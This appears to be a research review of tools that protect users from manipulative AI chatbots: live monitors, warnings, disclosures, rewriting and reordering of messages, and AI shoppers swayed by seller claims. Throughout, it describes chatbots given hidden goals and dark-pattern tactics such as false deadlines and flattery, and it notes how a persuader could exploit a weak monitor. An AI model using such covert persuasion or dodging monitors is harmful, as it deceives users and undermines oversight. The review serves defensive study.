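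The Manipulation Guesser caught 94% to 99% of the manipulative conversations, with a precision of 56% to 93%. But half of the conversations in the test were manipulative. Its best result implies a false-alarm rate of about 8%, so if only 5% of conversations were manipulative, about six in ten alarms would be wrong. In the worst combination, it flagged more than three quarters of the honest conversations. Chandler notes that it sometimes mistook a difference in style for manipulation. The second answer therefore seems more useful for the user to read than as the basis for an accusation.

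A second answer is also less neutral than a check on the sender. Chandler had to decide which side of each statement the evidence favoured, and counted it as true that quantitative easing (central banks' large-scale bond buying) primarily benefits the wealthy, which many economists would dispute. In five of the six combinations, TruthBot also increased the effect of an honest chatbot. That is welcome if TruthBot is right, but it means that TruthBot is itself persuading users. A filter can reduce this problem by showing its sources and adding missing facts without recommending a conclusion, though it still has to choose which facts to add.

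The second model may not be very independent either. In four of Chandler's six combinations, the same model wrote both answers under different instructions. Different instructions can evidently bring out facts that the first answer omitted, but two copies of a model have the same gaps in knowledge. A model from another company should help somewhat, though companies train their models on much of the same text. For shopping, the second model would also need current prices and reviews.

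### A seller who passes every check

Suppose the store in the washing-machine example drops its false deadline. Its website is 15 years old, its emails pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and its bot says it is an AI working for the store. Everything the bot says about the £640 machine is true, but it doesn't mention that this model often breaks down in its third year, or that another store sells an equally quiet one for £430.

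Checks on the sender, the sponsor and the facts would find nothing wrong. Comparing the pitch with an independent answer could reveal that it omits the poor repair record and the cheaper machine, but the same comparison would find omissions in almost any sales pitch, since stores aren't expected to advertise their rivals. EU consumer law prohibits leaving out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision. However, a court might have to decide whether a poor repair record counts, and a filter must respond within a second or two. The filter can show the shopper what the pitch left out, but it has no solid grounds for calling the store manipulative.

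## Warning the user during the conversation

A filter that has found a false deadline or a hidden aim still has to get the user to act on its warning. Three controlled trials from 2026 tested whether a live monitor can do this. In each, some participants chatted with a manipulative AI while a monitor warned them, and others chatted with the same AI without a monitor.

In every trial, at least one kind of warning made the persuader less effective. But the trials measured different outcomes, and only one tested how the warnings changed the effect of honest advice.

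| | *LLM Wardens* | AI Watchdog | DISARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 120 | 150 | 488 |
| Basis of the warnings | A model that read the whole chat | A classifier that read one exchange at a time | The persuader's own plan |
| Main measure of influence | The final decision | Suggestions accepted | Change in a belief |
| Comparison with an honest AI | Yes | No | No |

### Private advice from a second model

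*LLM Wardens* describes a preregistered trial in which each participant made four decisions with help from an AI. The AI was a persuader with a hidden goal in two of the decisions, chosen at random, and a benign agent with no hidden goal in the other two.

Some participants also had a "warden", a second model that read the conversation. After each message from the persuader, the warden either sent the participant a private note or stayed silent. It could not see the persuader's private reasoning or block anything. It was instructed to write two or three sentences with one concrete action, and to stay silent if its concerns were speculative. The persuader was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the older and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

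Participants without the monitor made the choice the persuader wanted 65.4% of the time, compared with 30.4% for those with it. The table shows how the drop varied between decisions.

| Decision | What the persuader wanted | Drop in its success |
|---|---|---|
| Which fund to invest in | A fund with a high broker's fee | 45 points |
| Which files a coding assistant may open | Access to the user's whole home folder | 39 points |
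| Which strategy to present to the board | The bold one, which the data suggested might pay less | 38 points |
| Which of two candidates to hire | The weaker candidate | 19 points (not significant) |

Each decision involved only about 30 manipulative conversations per group, so the ranking in the table may be partly chance.

The monitor's notes often did more than point out a tactic. In the investment task, a broker kept pushing a fund called Harbor on a participant who had correctly calculated that another fund had the higher expected value (the average payoff, weighted by probability). The monitor reported the pressure and also advised the participant to "Stick to your calculations on Expected Value". In the file-access task, it explained that a simple website project did not need access to the whole home folder. A note in the board task was closer to a pure warning about tactics, because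 it named the guilt and peer pressure in the persuader's message.

The trial therefore tested a mixture of warnings and second opinions. Some participants would have chosen the expensive fund without persuasion, and the monitor may have talked them out of it too. A filter that judges only how the bot argues would interfere less with people's choices but might also protect them less than these figures suggest.

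When the AI was benign, however, participants with the monitor made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often than those without it. This estimate comes from roughly 120 such conversations per group, so the true drop could be close to zero or about twice as large.

Most of the loss came from the hiring and investment tasks. In hiring, the monitor too often misclassified ordinary discussion of candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment task, it reinforced some participants' existing worry about the worst case and treated an honest broker's argument for the best average return as possible manipulation. The harm was less clear in the file-access task, where participants who refused access to a folder usually offered to upload the specific file instead. In the board task, participants with the monitor chose better even though the agent was honest, which is further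 evidence that the monitor worked partly as a second adviser.

Participants rated their trust in the monitor at 3.9 out of 5 on average. That trust helps when a warning is right but makes wrong warnings more harmful. Gupta and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Feeling the Facts* that a wearable device that checks spoken claims helped people tell true statements from false ones. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that a faulty monitor could also turn people away from accurate information.

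The researchers also tested whether the persuader did better when it had information about the participant. In one of each participant's two manipulative conversations, it received their personality scores and their answers to questions about chatbots, programming and investing. This made no significant difference in any task. The estimates ranged from 19 points worse to 20 points better, so the trial was probably too small to show whether the information helped.

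### Whether the monitor must match the persuader

The same team built COAX-BENCH, a set of 14 scenarios in which language models play every part, including the user. In one, a sales representative tries to sell a nonprofit a $1,200 subscription when the $700 one is enough. Across the simulations, persuaders achieved their hidden goals 34.7% of the time without a monitor and 12.3% with one. Benign agents' success also fell by 14.8 points, more than in the human trial.

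Simulations are easy to run, so the researchers could vary the monitor's strength. They used seven model families, including Claude and Gemini. Within each family, the strongest model played the persuader and the weakest played the user.

| Monitor | Persuader's success |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| As weak as the simulated user | 13.5% |
| Middling | 12.8% |
| As strong as the persuader | 10.8% |

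The weak monitor provided almost nine tenths as much protection as the strong one. This supports the Etzionis' argument that a guardian can be simpler than the system it watches, and it is encouraging for filters that run on the user's own device. In a separate comparison of small monitors, Gemma 3 4B was one of the two best at stopping persuaders while leaving benign agents alone. It has about 4 billion parameters, so a compressed version of roughly 2 gigabytes should fit on many recent phones.

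However, the persuaders' general instructions did not mention a monitor. A persuader told about one could look for tactics that a weak monitor misses, which might make the gap between weak and strong monitors much wider.

A simpler defence did nearly as well as a monitor in the simulations. The researchers instructed the simulated user to look out for urgency, claims of authority, guilt and flattery, and to ask for evidence or refuse when it found them. Several monitors did better than this sceptical prompt, but it was competitive with the rest. A few lines of instructions may therefore give an AI agent that shops on someone's behalf much of the benefit of a monitor without the cost of running a second model.

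The results are a poor guide to how people would behave. Simulated users followed the monitor's advice against persuaders extremely closely, and more closely than people did in three of the four tasks common to both studies. No single model predicted human decisions well. The researchers recommend using COAX-BENCH to compare monitors rather than to estimate how many people a persuader would fool.

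One comparison of this kind suggests that a filter could reduce false alarms by showing only high-risk notes, although some manipulation would then go unmentioned. The monitor marked each note as medium or high risk. It sent more than twice as many high-risk notes about persuaders as about benign agents, but more medium-risk notes about benign agents. The researchers did not test showing only the high-risk notes.

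### How much a warning should ask of the user

Users can easily ignore a warning that requires no action, but they may get irritated and turn the filter off if a warning stops the conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared these approaches in a preregistered experiment with 150 Americans, divided into five groups of 30.

Every participant planned the Paris trip with the chatbot and then used it to research a work presentation on the pros and cons of social media. The chatbot sent 28 messages in all, and the researchers had instructed it to use a dark pattern in ten of them. Participants made a choice after each of those ten. In two cases they chose between named options, such as the two hotels, and in the other eight they accepted or declined a suggestion.

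Whenever the animated dog barked, it named the suspected pattern and asked a question that prompted the participant to reconsider the exchange. One group could dismiss the question, while another had to type an answer before continuing the chat. Two other groups got no live warnings but read a briefing about the five dark patterns beforehand, and one of these groups also practised by writing a manipulative message.

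| Group | Steered suggestions accepted | Manipulative messages reported |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live warning, can be dismissed | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live warning, written answer required | 63.0% | 0.7% |

The dismissable warning was the only one to reduce acceptance significantly. Acceptance fell by 18 points, but with groups this small, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 28 points. The difference was clearest in the hotel choice, where half of the participants without help chose the hotel with the higher price and lower ratings, compared with 13% of those who got dismissable warnings.

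The researchers had predicted that the compulsory answer would protect people best. In earlier experiments with single decisions, making people stop and think had reduced their reliance on bad AI advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing an answer may have used up attention that participants needed to judge the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention.

Repetition is another possible explanation. The published averages imply that participants received about 13 warnings in 28 messages, some of them false alarms. Those in the compulsory group therefore had to write an answer after nearly half the messages, and many may have typed anything that let them continue. But the trial doesn't show that compulsory answers are worse, because the two groups with live warnings did not differ significantly.

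It is also unclear how much the participants gained by accepting fewer suggestions. For example, the researchers had told the chatbot to compliment the user before making a suggestion, but an outing suggested after flattery can still be a good idea. The hotel result is more convincing, since one hotel was worse by both measures the participants could check. The published results also cover only the choices that followed dark patterns. Without a benign agent for comparison, they can't rule out that the dog simply made people warier of everything the chatbot suggested.

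### Warnings based on the persuader's own plan

A weak result in such a trial could mean that warnings don't work or that the monitor gave the wrong ones. Smith and colleagues removed most of this uncertainty by basing DISARM's warnings on the persuader's plan for each reply. A real filter would not have access to that plan.

The 488 participants, all in the US, first rated how true they thought eight statements were, from 0 to 100. They then picked a topic on which their belief and confidence were low and asked a chatbot for advice about it. The chatbot, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had secret instructions to promote a harmful view, such as one in favour of taking high risks with money. Each participant sent between seven and ten messages and then rated the statement on their topic again.

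For the 238 participants who had DISARM, the warnings came in several layers:

1. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice in the middle of the screen stated that the chatbot could be manipulative. It also named the kind of pressure in the latest reply: emotional, cognitive or social.
2. A short tutorial explained the other features, and DISARM then stayed in the background.
3. A small tag appeared under every reply that used a manipulative tactic.
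4. Participants who clicked on a reply saw the manipulative phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might affect them and the hidden aim behind it.
5. A summary in the style of a nutrition label counted the tactics used so far.

This design came from interviews with 12 people who had tried a prototype. Hardly anyone used the prototype's permanent side panel, which listed every tactic in detail, because there was too much to read. The short tags worked better. One person had felt pushed by the chatbot without knowing how, and found that the tags made this clearer. Most of the 12 also wanted to continue the conversation without repeated interruptions, which fits with the AI Watchdog trial, where dismissable warnings did better.

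Participants without DISARM moved an average of 15.3 points towards the harmful view, compared with 3.3 points for those with it, a reduction of 78%. The effect did not differ significantly between topics, and the sample was large enough that the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The reduction is roughly what warnings might achieve if detection were nearly perfect. A filter using only the text would do worse, perhaps much worse, as the team's failed classifier suggests. Some of the measured effect may also come from how people answer surveys. Someone who has just read that a chatbot is manipulating them may report an unchanged belief because that seems the sensible answer, even if the chatbot still influences what they later do with their savings.

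DISARM also lowered participants' opinion of the chatbot. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated its good intentions at 3.5, compared with 5.0 in the other group. The lower rating was justified, because the chatbot had a harmful aim. But some of the distrust may have spread to other systems. After the researchers revealed the hidden aim to everyone, agreement that AI assistants in general have their users' best interests in mind fell from 4.6 to 4.2 among participants who had used DISARM, but hardly changed among the others.

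Such caution could be useful, or it could lead people to reject good advice. The trial can't show which, because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot. A future trial could add the beneficial and neutral chatbots from the team's PUPPET study.

### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

The results of the AI Watchdog trial don't fit well with the idea that warnings work by helping people notice manipulation, which they then resist. Participants could click a flag on any message they found manipulative, and the researchers had registered flag use as their main outcome. Eighty percent of participants flagged none of the ten manipulative messages, and no group flagged significantly more than the group without help.

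This may be partly because people who got the dismissable warnings had little reason to report what the dog had already reported. But when asked afterwards how present dark patterns had been, this group gave an average of 3.1 out of 7, slightly lower than the 3.5 in the group without help. Participants resisted more of the chatbot's suggestions but did not become measurably more aware of manipulation.

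People can also recognize persuasion without resisting it. In the sponsored-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the labels and warning helped people identify the promoted books but did not significantly change their choices. In the AI Watchdog trial, participants most often flagged the chatbot's claims to human memories or feelings, but still accepted 73% of the suggestions that came with them. People who scored better on a test of spotting misinformation flagged more messages but were no less likely to follow the chatbot.

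DISARM changed both what people thought of the chatbot and what they believed, but even its users seldom confronted the persuader. Smith and colleagues sorted the 1,927 messages these participants wrote by how they responded to the chatbot. (A message could belong to more than one category.)

| Response | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| No resistance | 40.5% |
| Arguing against the advice | 28.4% |
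| Asking for a different kind of answer, or refusing a suggestion | 24.0% |
| Expressing disbelief, discomfort or anger | 7.0% |
| Challenging the chatbot's motives | 4.6% |

Participants who offered less resistance tended to move further towards the harmful view (correlation 0.28). People who were unconvinced from the start would also have argued more, so this doesn't prove that arguing back protects people. The researchers did not sort the messages of participants without DISARM, so we don't know whether the warnings led to more pushback.

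A filter's makers should therefore test what users decide, and not rely on surveys of whether users noticed the manipulation or liked the filter. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that a filter that changes decisions without making its users more aware is "a second layer of persuasion", and that someone with bad intentions could use the same method to steer people. They want independent auditors to examine filters as well as chatbots. DISARM's highlighted phrases are a partial safeguard, since users can read the phrase and decide whether the warning is fair.

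### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

All three teams recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Such participants are used to experiments and may expect researchers to deceive them. They also included few older people like Gwern's great-aunt. The average age in the *LLM Wardens* trial was under 30, and only 14 of the 488 people in the DISARM trial were over 65.

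The participants' choices had few real consequences. Nobody in the AI Watchdog trial paid for or stayed in the worse hotel, and the funds in the *LLM Wardens* trial were simulated. People might check advice more carefully when their own money is at risk, which would leave fewer bad choices for a monitor to prevent. A short warning might also be less likely to make them give up a deal they really want.

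The persuaders also followed instructions written for an experiment, and the one in the DISARM trial backed off whenever a participant resisted. A bot that a company trained on thousands of successful sales would probably be more persistent and learn which customers ignore warnings.

Each trial lasted a single session, so none shows whether people still pay attention to the warnings after a month. Browser warnings lose their effect with repetition, even though few browser users saw 13 in half an hour. A monitor would probably have to warn far less often to remain useful.

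The trials also left out the simplest defence, which is to end the conversation. Participants in the DISARM trial had to send at least seven messages, even if they had stopped trusting the chatbot after three. Smith and colleagues worry that a monitor could become a "protective honeypot" by reassuring people that it is safe to stay in a conversation they would be better off ending. They suggest that future filters should sometimes advise users to start a new chat, switch to another assistant or consult a non-AI source.

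### Whether the wording of the warning matters

None of the trials shows which part of a monitor protects people. Users may learn something from the warning, the interruption may give them a moment to think, or just knowing that something is checking the conversation may make them more careful. In *LLM Wardens*, participants had either both the monitor and its detailed advice or neither. DISARM's users got the notice, tutorial, tags and summary together, so Smith and colleagues could not separate their effects.

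The only direct comparison comes from the COAX-BENCH simulations, in which the researchers replaced the monitor's notes with a fixed notice that the conversation carried some risk, without explaining why. Persuaders succeeded 23 percentage points more often against simulated users who got this notice than against those who got the full notes. This suggests the explanation matters, but the simulated users were language models, which are trained to follow written instructions, and people may respond quite differently. The researchers want to repeat the comparison with human users.

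A human trial could give one group a monitor that explains each tactic and another group a monitor that sends the same vague warning equally often. A third group could get vague warnings at random moments. If all three groups resisted persuasion equally well, the filter would have little need to detect tactics.

In the AI Watchdog trial, a briefing before the chat may have provided much of the benefit of warnings during it. Participants who only read the briefing accepted about 60% of the steered suggestions, compared with 71.7% for those who had no help and 53.7% for those who saw dismissable warnings. The briefing group did not differ significantly from either. With 30 people in each group, the trial could not establish whether a monitor that reads every message protects people better than a briefing they read once.

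## Whether a general warning does as well as a detector

A short notice that a chatbot may try to persuade the user, which psychologists call a forewarning, is much easier to build than a detector that monitors messages live. A forewarning needs no classifier and no access to the messages, so nothing the user writes has to leave the device. If it protects people about as well as a detector does, there is little reason to build the detector.

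### One paragraph about chatbots in general

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a one-paragraph warning. Participants who saw it read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. A control group saw no warning. Everyone then had at least three exchanges with a chatbot instructed to change their view, usually by arguing against the side they started on.

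In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty. Some of them also learned which side the chatbot would take.

Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. The general warning lowered the change by 1.8 points in the housing experiment and 3.2 points in the other, on scales from 0 to 100. The percentage is the better summary because the chatbots moved people much further on some questions than on others.

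Naming the chatbot's side made no clear difference, although the second experiment could have missed a gap of about 3 points in either direction. This is useful for a filter, which seldom has access to a persuader's instructions, because the general warning works without them.

The warnings also had no significant effect on trust in generative AI, which fell by less than one point out of 100. But people can keep their general trust in AI and still discount good advice from a particular chatbot. Every chatbot in these experiments was used to persuade, so the results don't show how the warnings would affect people's responses to an honest one.

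### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared two kinds of disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults chatted with a GPT-5.6 model about one of 60 policies, chosen because AI had been persuasive on them in earlier research. The researchers presented the chatbot as campaign outreach and instructed it to argue with facts and evidence without revealing that it aimed to persuade.

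One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge and a statement that the chatbot was not a person. A third saw the same card with theChatbot's assigned position and its instructions added, including the instruction to hide its goal. Both cards stayed on screen for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the main point during the chat.

| What people were told | Average shift towards the campaign's position |
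|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
| It is an AI | 13.1 points |
| It is an AI, and these are its aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

After statistical adjustment, disclosing the aim lowered persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone. The label by itself, which is the kind of disclosure the EU has required since August, made practically no difference. Hardly anyone needed it, since at least 98% of each group knew they had talked to an AI. Nearly 30% of the people who saw no label later wrongly remembered seeing one.

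People who knew the aim reported looking for flaws in the arguments more often. They rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it, by about a third of a point on seven-point scales.

That penalty gives a campaign a good reason not to disclose its aim. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the disclosure depends on the honesty of the company or campaign that writes it, and they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. A user-side filter can't produce the same card without access to the chatbot's instructions, but it could show the general warning, perhaps with the name of the organisation that runs the chat.

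### Why knowing the aim creates resistance

Both experiments draw on a theory from consumer research. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) proposed that people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and use this knowledge to cope with attempts to influence them. For example, a shopper who realises that a friendly remark is part of a sales pitch may give it less weight.

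Older experiments mostly support this. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, combined 17 studies in which warned and unwarned people received the same message. On average, the warning reduced persuasion by about 0.4 standard deviations. Disclosing the aim in the UK experiment had a somewhat smaller effect, at 0.25.

The resistance has two main explanations. One is reactance, in which people resent pressure on their freedom to hold a view and reject the message without thinking much about the subject. The other is counterarguing, in which the warning prompts people to think of objections. In three experiments that Wood and Quinn reviewed, the resistance disappeared when researchers distracted people between the warning and the message. This fits counterarguing better, since thinking of objections takes attention. Warnings also tended to work better when the topic mattered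 to the person, though many of those comparisons had only 10 to 40 people per group.

A notice may therefore do little for a tired shopper comparing washing machines on a crowded train. The studies also don't cover a notice that someone reads once when installing a filter, because Wood and Quinn included only warnings given within 15 minutes of the message.

When warned people counterargue, they tend to think of reasons to keep the view they already hold, so a warning could protect a mistaken belief as well as a correct one. The UK experiment is somewhat reassuring, because the disclosure increased counterarguing by a similar amount whether or not people had supported the policy beforehand.

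### Warnings that made little difference

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, found a much weaker effect. In their first experiment, 1,290 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with GPT-4, which had instructions to change their minds. With the standard introduction, belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100. Another 132 people also learned in advance that the AI would try to persuade them their belief was untrue. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, which was not significantly less.

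Presenting the conversation as a debate made no detectable difference either. The AI lost most of its influence only when the researchers told it not to use evidence or reasoning. In that case, belief fell by just 3.8 points.

Warnings also failed in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026). In its experiments, 2,582 people wrote about public issues, some with an AI that suggested how to complete their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and the writers' opinions moved towards it. Warning them before or after they wrote didn't reduce the effect. Such suggestions may be harder to argue against because they appear as part of the user's own sentence and most participants didn't notice the bias.

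Results from shopping studies are also mixed. "Sponsored" labels and a warning had little effect in the eBook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, but the advance briefings tested by Poonsiriwong and colleagues may have helped somewhat.

### What might reconcile the results

The conspiracy experiment may not contradict the political ones. Its best estimate is that the AI kept 84% of its effect after the warning, but the plausible range is 49% to 125%, which just includes the halving seen in the political experiments.

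The wording may also have mattered. The notice in the conspiracy experiment stated the AI's aim but also called it "neutral and non-judgmental". Orchinik and Rand told people nearly the opposite, and the card in the UK experiment said that the chatbot had orders to hide its goal. In *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015) propose that people contest a message mainly when they worry about deception. If so, a warning has to give people some reason to doubt what they will read, and stating the AI's aim may not be enough.

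Another possibility is that attitudes and factual beliefs respond differently to warnings. Whether a neighbourhood should have denser housing depends partly on values, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides. Someone who knows that the chatbot is arguing for one side can guess that it has left out the other. Factual claims are often harder to dismiss this way. For example, the AI claimed that the flag in the moon landing had a horizontal rod along its top edge. If that is true, it explains why the flag stood out from its pole, whatever the AI was trying to achieve. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs.

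Another possible explanation is that warnings weaken poor arguments more than good ones. But the chatbot in the UK experiment relied on facts and still lost half its effect. In the housing experiment, some chatbots used facts and others used emotional appeals, and the researchers found no sign that the warning worked better against either. The explanation remains possible, because facts about housing may support a policy less conclusively than the rod explains the flag. Researchers could test it by giving the same warning before strong and weak arguments on the same question.

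If warnings do make one-sided arguments less persuasive while leaving the effect of strong evidence mostly intact, they would be more selective than they look. They would also let the user decide which arguments to discount. For now, this is only a hopeful reading, because the experiments behind it differ in many other ways.

### Whether general caution spares honest requests

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, ran one of the few tests to include a worthy cause. They built a tutorial in which people act as a language model in training, for example by predicting the next word. Afterwards, 274 Americans each talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money from them for no particular cause, and one recommended hotels, favouring some over others.

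The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the tutorial than after a video about the history of AI, though the result was only just statistically significant. All three chatbots persuaded a smaller share of people, including the one that raised money for charity. Among people who paid, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity than the comparison group did ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot that had no cause ($43 against $61). Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that people had become more discerning. However, these averages leave out everyone who gave nothing, and the experiment was too small to show whether the tutorial discouraged people from agreeing to the bad request more than the good one.

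### What a detector has to beat

A notice before every conversation works like a filter that always raises an alarm. Its recall is 100%, but so is its false-alarm rate, and its precision equals the base rate. If 5% of conversations are manipulative, 95% of the notices come before harmless ones. These false alarms may each do less harm than a specific accusation, because the notice only says that the chatbot might be biased. But users who see it before every chat will probably soon stop reading it.

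A detector should therefore have its biggest advantage where manipulation is rare and hard to predict. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot argued against its users' position on universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. A general warning would have been irrelevant to most of their conversations, while a good detector could have warned them only when the subject came up. But it would have had little effect to prevent, because eight weeks of this persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation.

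In conversations where persuasion is likely, such as a chat with a sales bot or a campaign, a general warning may already halve the effect, and a detector has to do better than that. Trials that compare a detector with no help can overstate the value of detection. DISARM, for instance, reduced the shift in belief by 78%, but it included a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. If that warning alone had halved the shift, it would account for nearly two thirds of the benefit, and the tags and highlighted phrases would account for the rest.

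A direct comparison would need three groups: one with no help, one with a general warning before the chat, and one with a live monitor that reads only the text. Half of each group would talk to a persuader and half to an agent that gives honest advice on the same decision. The monitor would be worth using instead of the warning if it stopped more manipulation, or if it stopped the same amount and interfered less with honest advice. It might do neither, since the monitor in the *LLM Wardens* trial also led some people to reject good advice.

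Such a trial is affordable. Judging by the precision of the UK experiment, 3,000 people, with 500 in each of the six combinations, would give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.5 points between the warning and the monitor. That is slightly fewer than the 3,208 people whose answers Orchinik and Rand analysed. The researchers could then follow some of the participants through a month of mostly harmless conversations to find out whether people still read the general warning by the time they encounter a persuader.

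## Rewriting, blocking and replying on the user's behalf

Besides warning the user, a filter can go further and rewrite a message, hide it, or handle the whole conversation with the persuader without showing it to the user. These actions require less of the user but give the filter more control over the user's decision.

### Rewriting the message

Barnes suggested in 2021 that software could edit persuasive text to keep the ideas and remove the charisma. *Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does something similar with two language models. The first, the Detector, looks for 23 persuasion techniques in a text, such as appeals to fear and false dilemmas. The second, the Defender, receives the text and the Detector's findings, with instructions to correct the problems, keep all the original information and return only the new text.

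The Defender relies on what the Detector finds. Appeals to authority and fear were easy to detect, but several models almost always failed on red herrings (irrelevant distractions) and attacks on someone's reputation. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 3, so current models would probably do better.

The Defender's instructions also conflict when the manipulation is itself information. Suppose the store's bot writes: "The £640 model is the quietest we sell, and most people in small flats choose it. The price goes up at midnight. I'd hate you to miss it." A filter might turn this into: "The £640 model is the quietest in the range. Many people in small flats choose it. The price may rise soon."

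| Original | Rewrite | What the shopper loses or gains |
|---|---|---|
| "the quietest we sell" | "the quietest in the range" | A seller's claim now sounds like an independent description |
| "most people in small flats choose it" | "Many people in small flats choose it" | The filter has added a weaker claim that the store never made, still without evidence |
| "goes up at midnight" | "may rise soon" | If the deadline is real, the shopper loses the exact time. If it is false, some of the pressure remains |
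| "I'd hate you to miss it" | (removed) | The emotional pressure is gone, but so is a clue to how the store sells |

The most important loss may be the clue that pushy wording gives about the seller. A shopper who reads the original messages might decide not to trust the store, but the rewritten ones sound calm and fair, so rewriting can make a manipulative seller look more honest. It can also cause confusion if the shopper later holds the store to words that the filter wrote. Marking each change and keeping the original one click away would help with both problems.

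Volkova and colleagues base their system on inoculation theory, the idea that people learn to resist persuasion by seeing a weakened form of it along with a warning and counterarguments. But a silent rewrite gives readers no such practice, because it removes the persuasive technique without telling them it was there. The researchers also measured results with software that scores a text's emotion, sentiment and moral language, so they did not test whether readers became harder to persuade.

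No published study seems to have tested whether a filter's rewrites persuade people less than the originals. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024) examines how far models add or remove persuasive language when they rewrite a text, but it measures the wording, not the effect on readers' beliefs.

Rewriting might have only a small effect on a pitch full of facts, because a rewrite that keeps all the information also keeps the checkable claims that were associated with stronger persuasion in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. If those claims are false, a politer tone won't protect the shopper from them.

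Researchers could test the effect of rewriting directly by adapting a study from *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026). In that study, 7,996 readers rated their views on political propositions before and after reading paragraphs written with or without AI help, with an off-topic paragraph as a control. The adapted study would replace the political paragraphs with original and filtered sales messages.

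### Moving and hiding messages

A filter can reorder a feed or an inbox while leaving every message intact. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested this on people's own X feeds in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, and *Science* published the experiment in 2025. The 1,256 participants who completed it were American Democrats and Republicans who had installed a browser extension in the summer of 2024.

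The extension intercepted the feed and sent it to the researchers' server, where a language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these features counted as polarising. This process delayed the feed by about three seconds when a participant first opened it.

The study lasted ten days, and the extension changed nothing for the first three. Over the next seven, it moved polarising posts far down the feed for some of the 727 people in one experiment, which cut their exposure to such posts by 91%. Afterwards, this group rated their feelings towards the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100 (plausible range 0.2 to 4.1). The researchers compare the size of this change to about three years of rising hostility between American parties.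 The group also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, but this effect was gone by the final survey.

The change in feelings is small, but this is the closest field evidence for a filter that changes what people see. Software in the users' browsers rearranged real messages on a real platform without the platform's help, and a language model evaluated the messages as they arrived. The trials of live monitors, by contrast, used chats that the researchers had set up.

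The experiment still differs from a persuasion filter. It targeted hostile political content rather than manipulation by AI systems, it measured feelings rather than purchases or votes, and the researchers decided which posts to move. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which suggests that reordering is much less irritating than repeated warnings. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, the extension added polarising posts to the feed, and feelings towards the other party cooled by 2.5 degrees. A filter that reorders messages should therefore keep a list of what it has moved, so that users can object to changes they would otherwise not notice.

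Users could still see the posts that the extension moved down if they scrolled far enough. They can't read a blocked message unless the filter keeps it in a folder, as mail programs do with spam. Blocking also disrupts a live chat, because the bot's next reply may refer to a message the user never saw. It therefore suits unsolicited messages better than chats the user has started, apart from the objections to letting software decide what someone may read.

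### When the assistant becomes the customer

The user can also leave the whole conversation to an assistant. For example, a shopper might ask for a quiet washing machine under £700. The assistant deals with the store's bot, and the shopper sees only the result. The bot can no longer flatter or rush the shopper, but it can try to influence the assistant.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how large a price increase an AI shopper will accept when a seller adds a claim to a product's description. They showed a model two closely matched products, added one sentence to one product's description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The table gives the price increase that cancelled out the effect of each sentence for headphones.

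| Added sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |

For GPT-4o, the best-seller claim was worth about $17 on a $130 product. Claude Sonnet's low figures partly reflect how strongly it reacted to price, since it still preferred the recommended headphones when prices were equal. These are older models, and preferring a popular product isn't necessarily a mistake. But a seller can make a best-seller claim for free, and the models had no way to check it.

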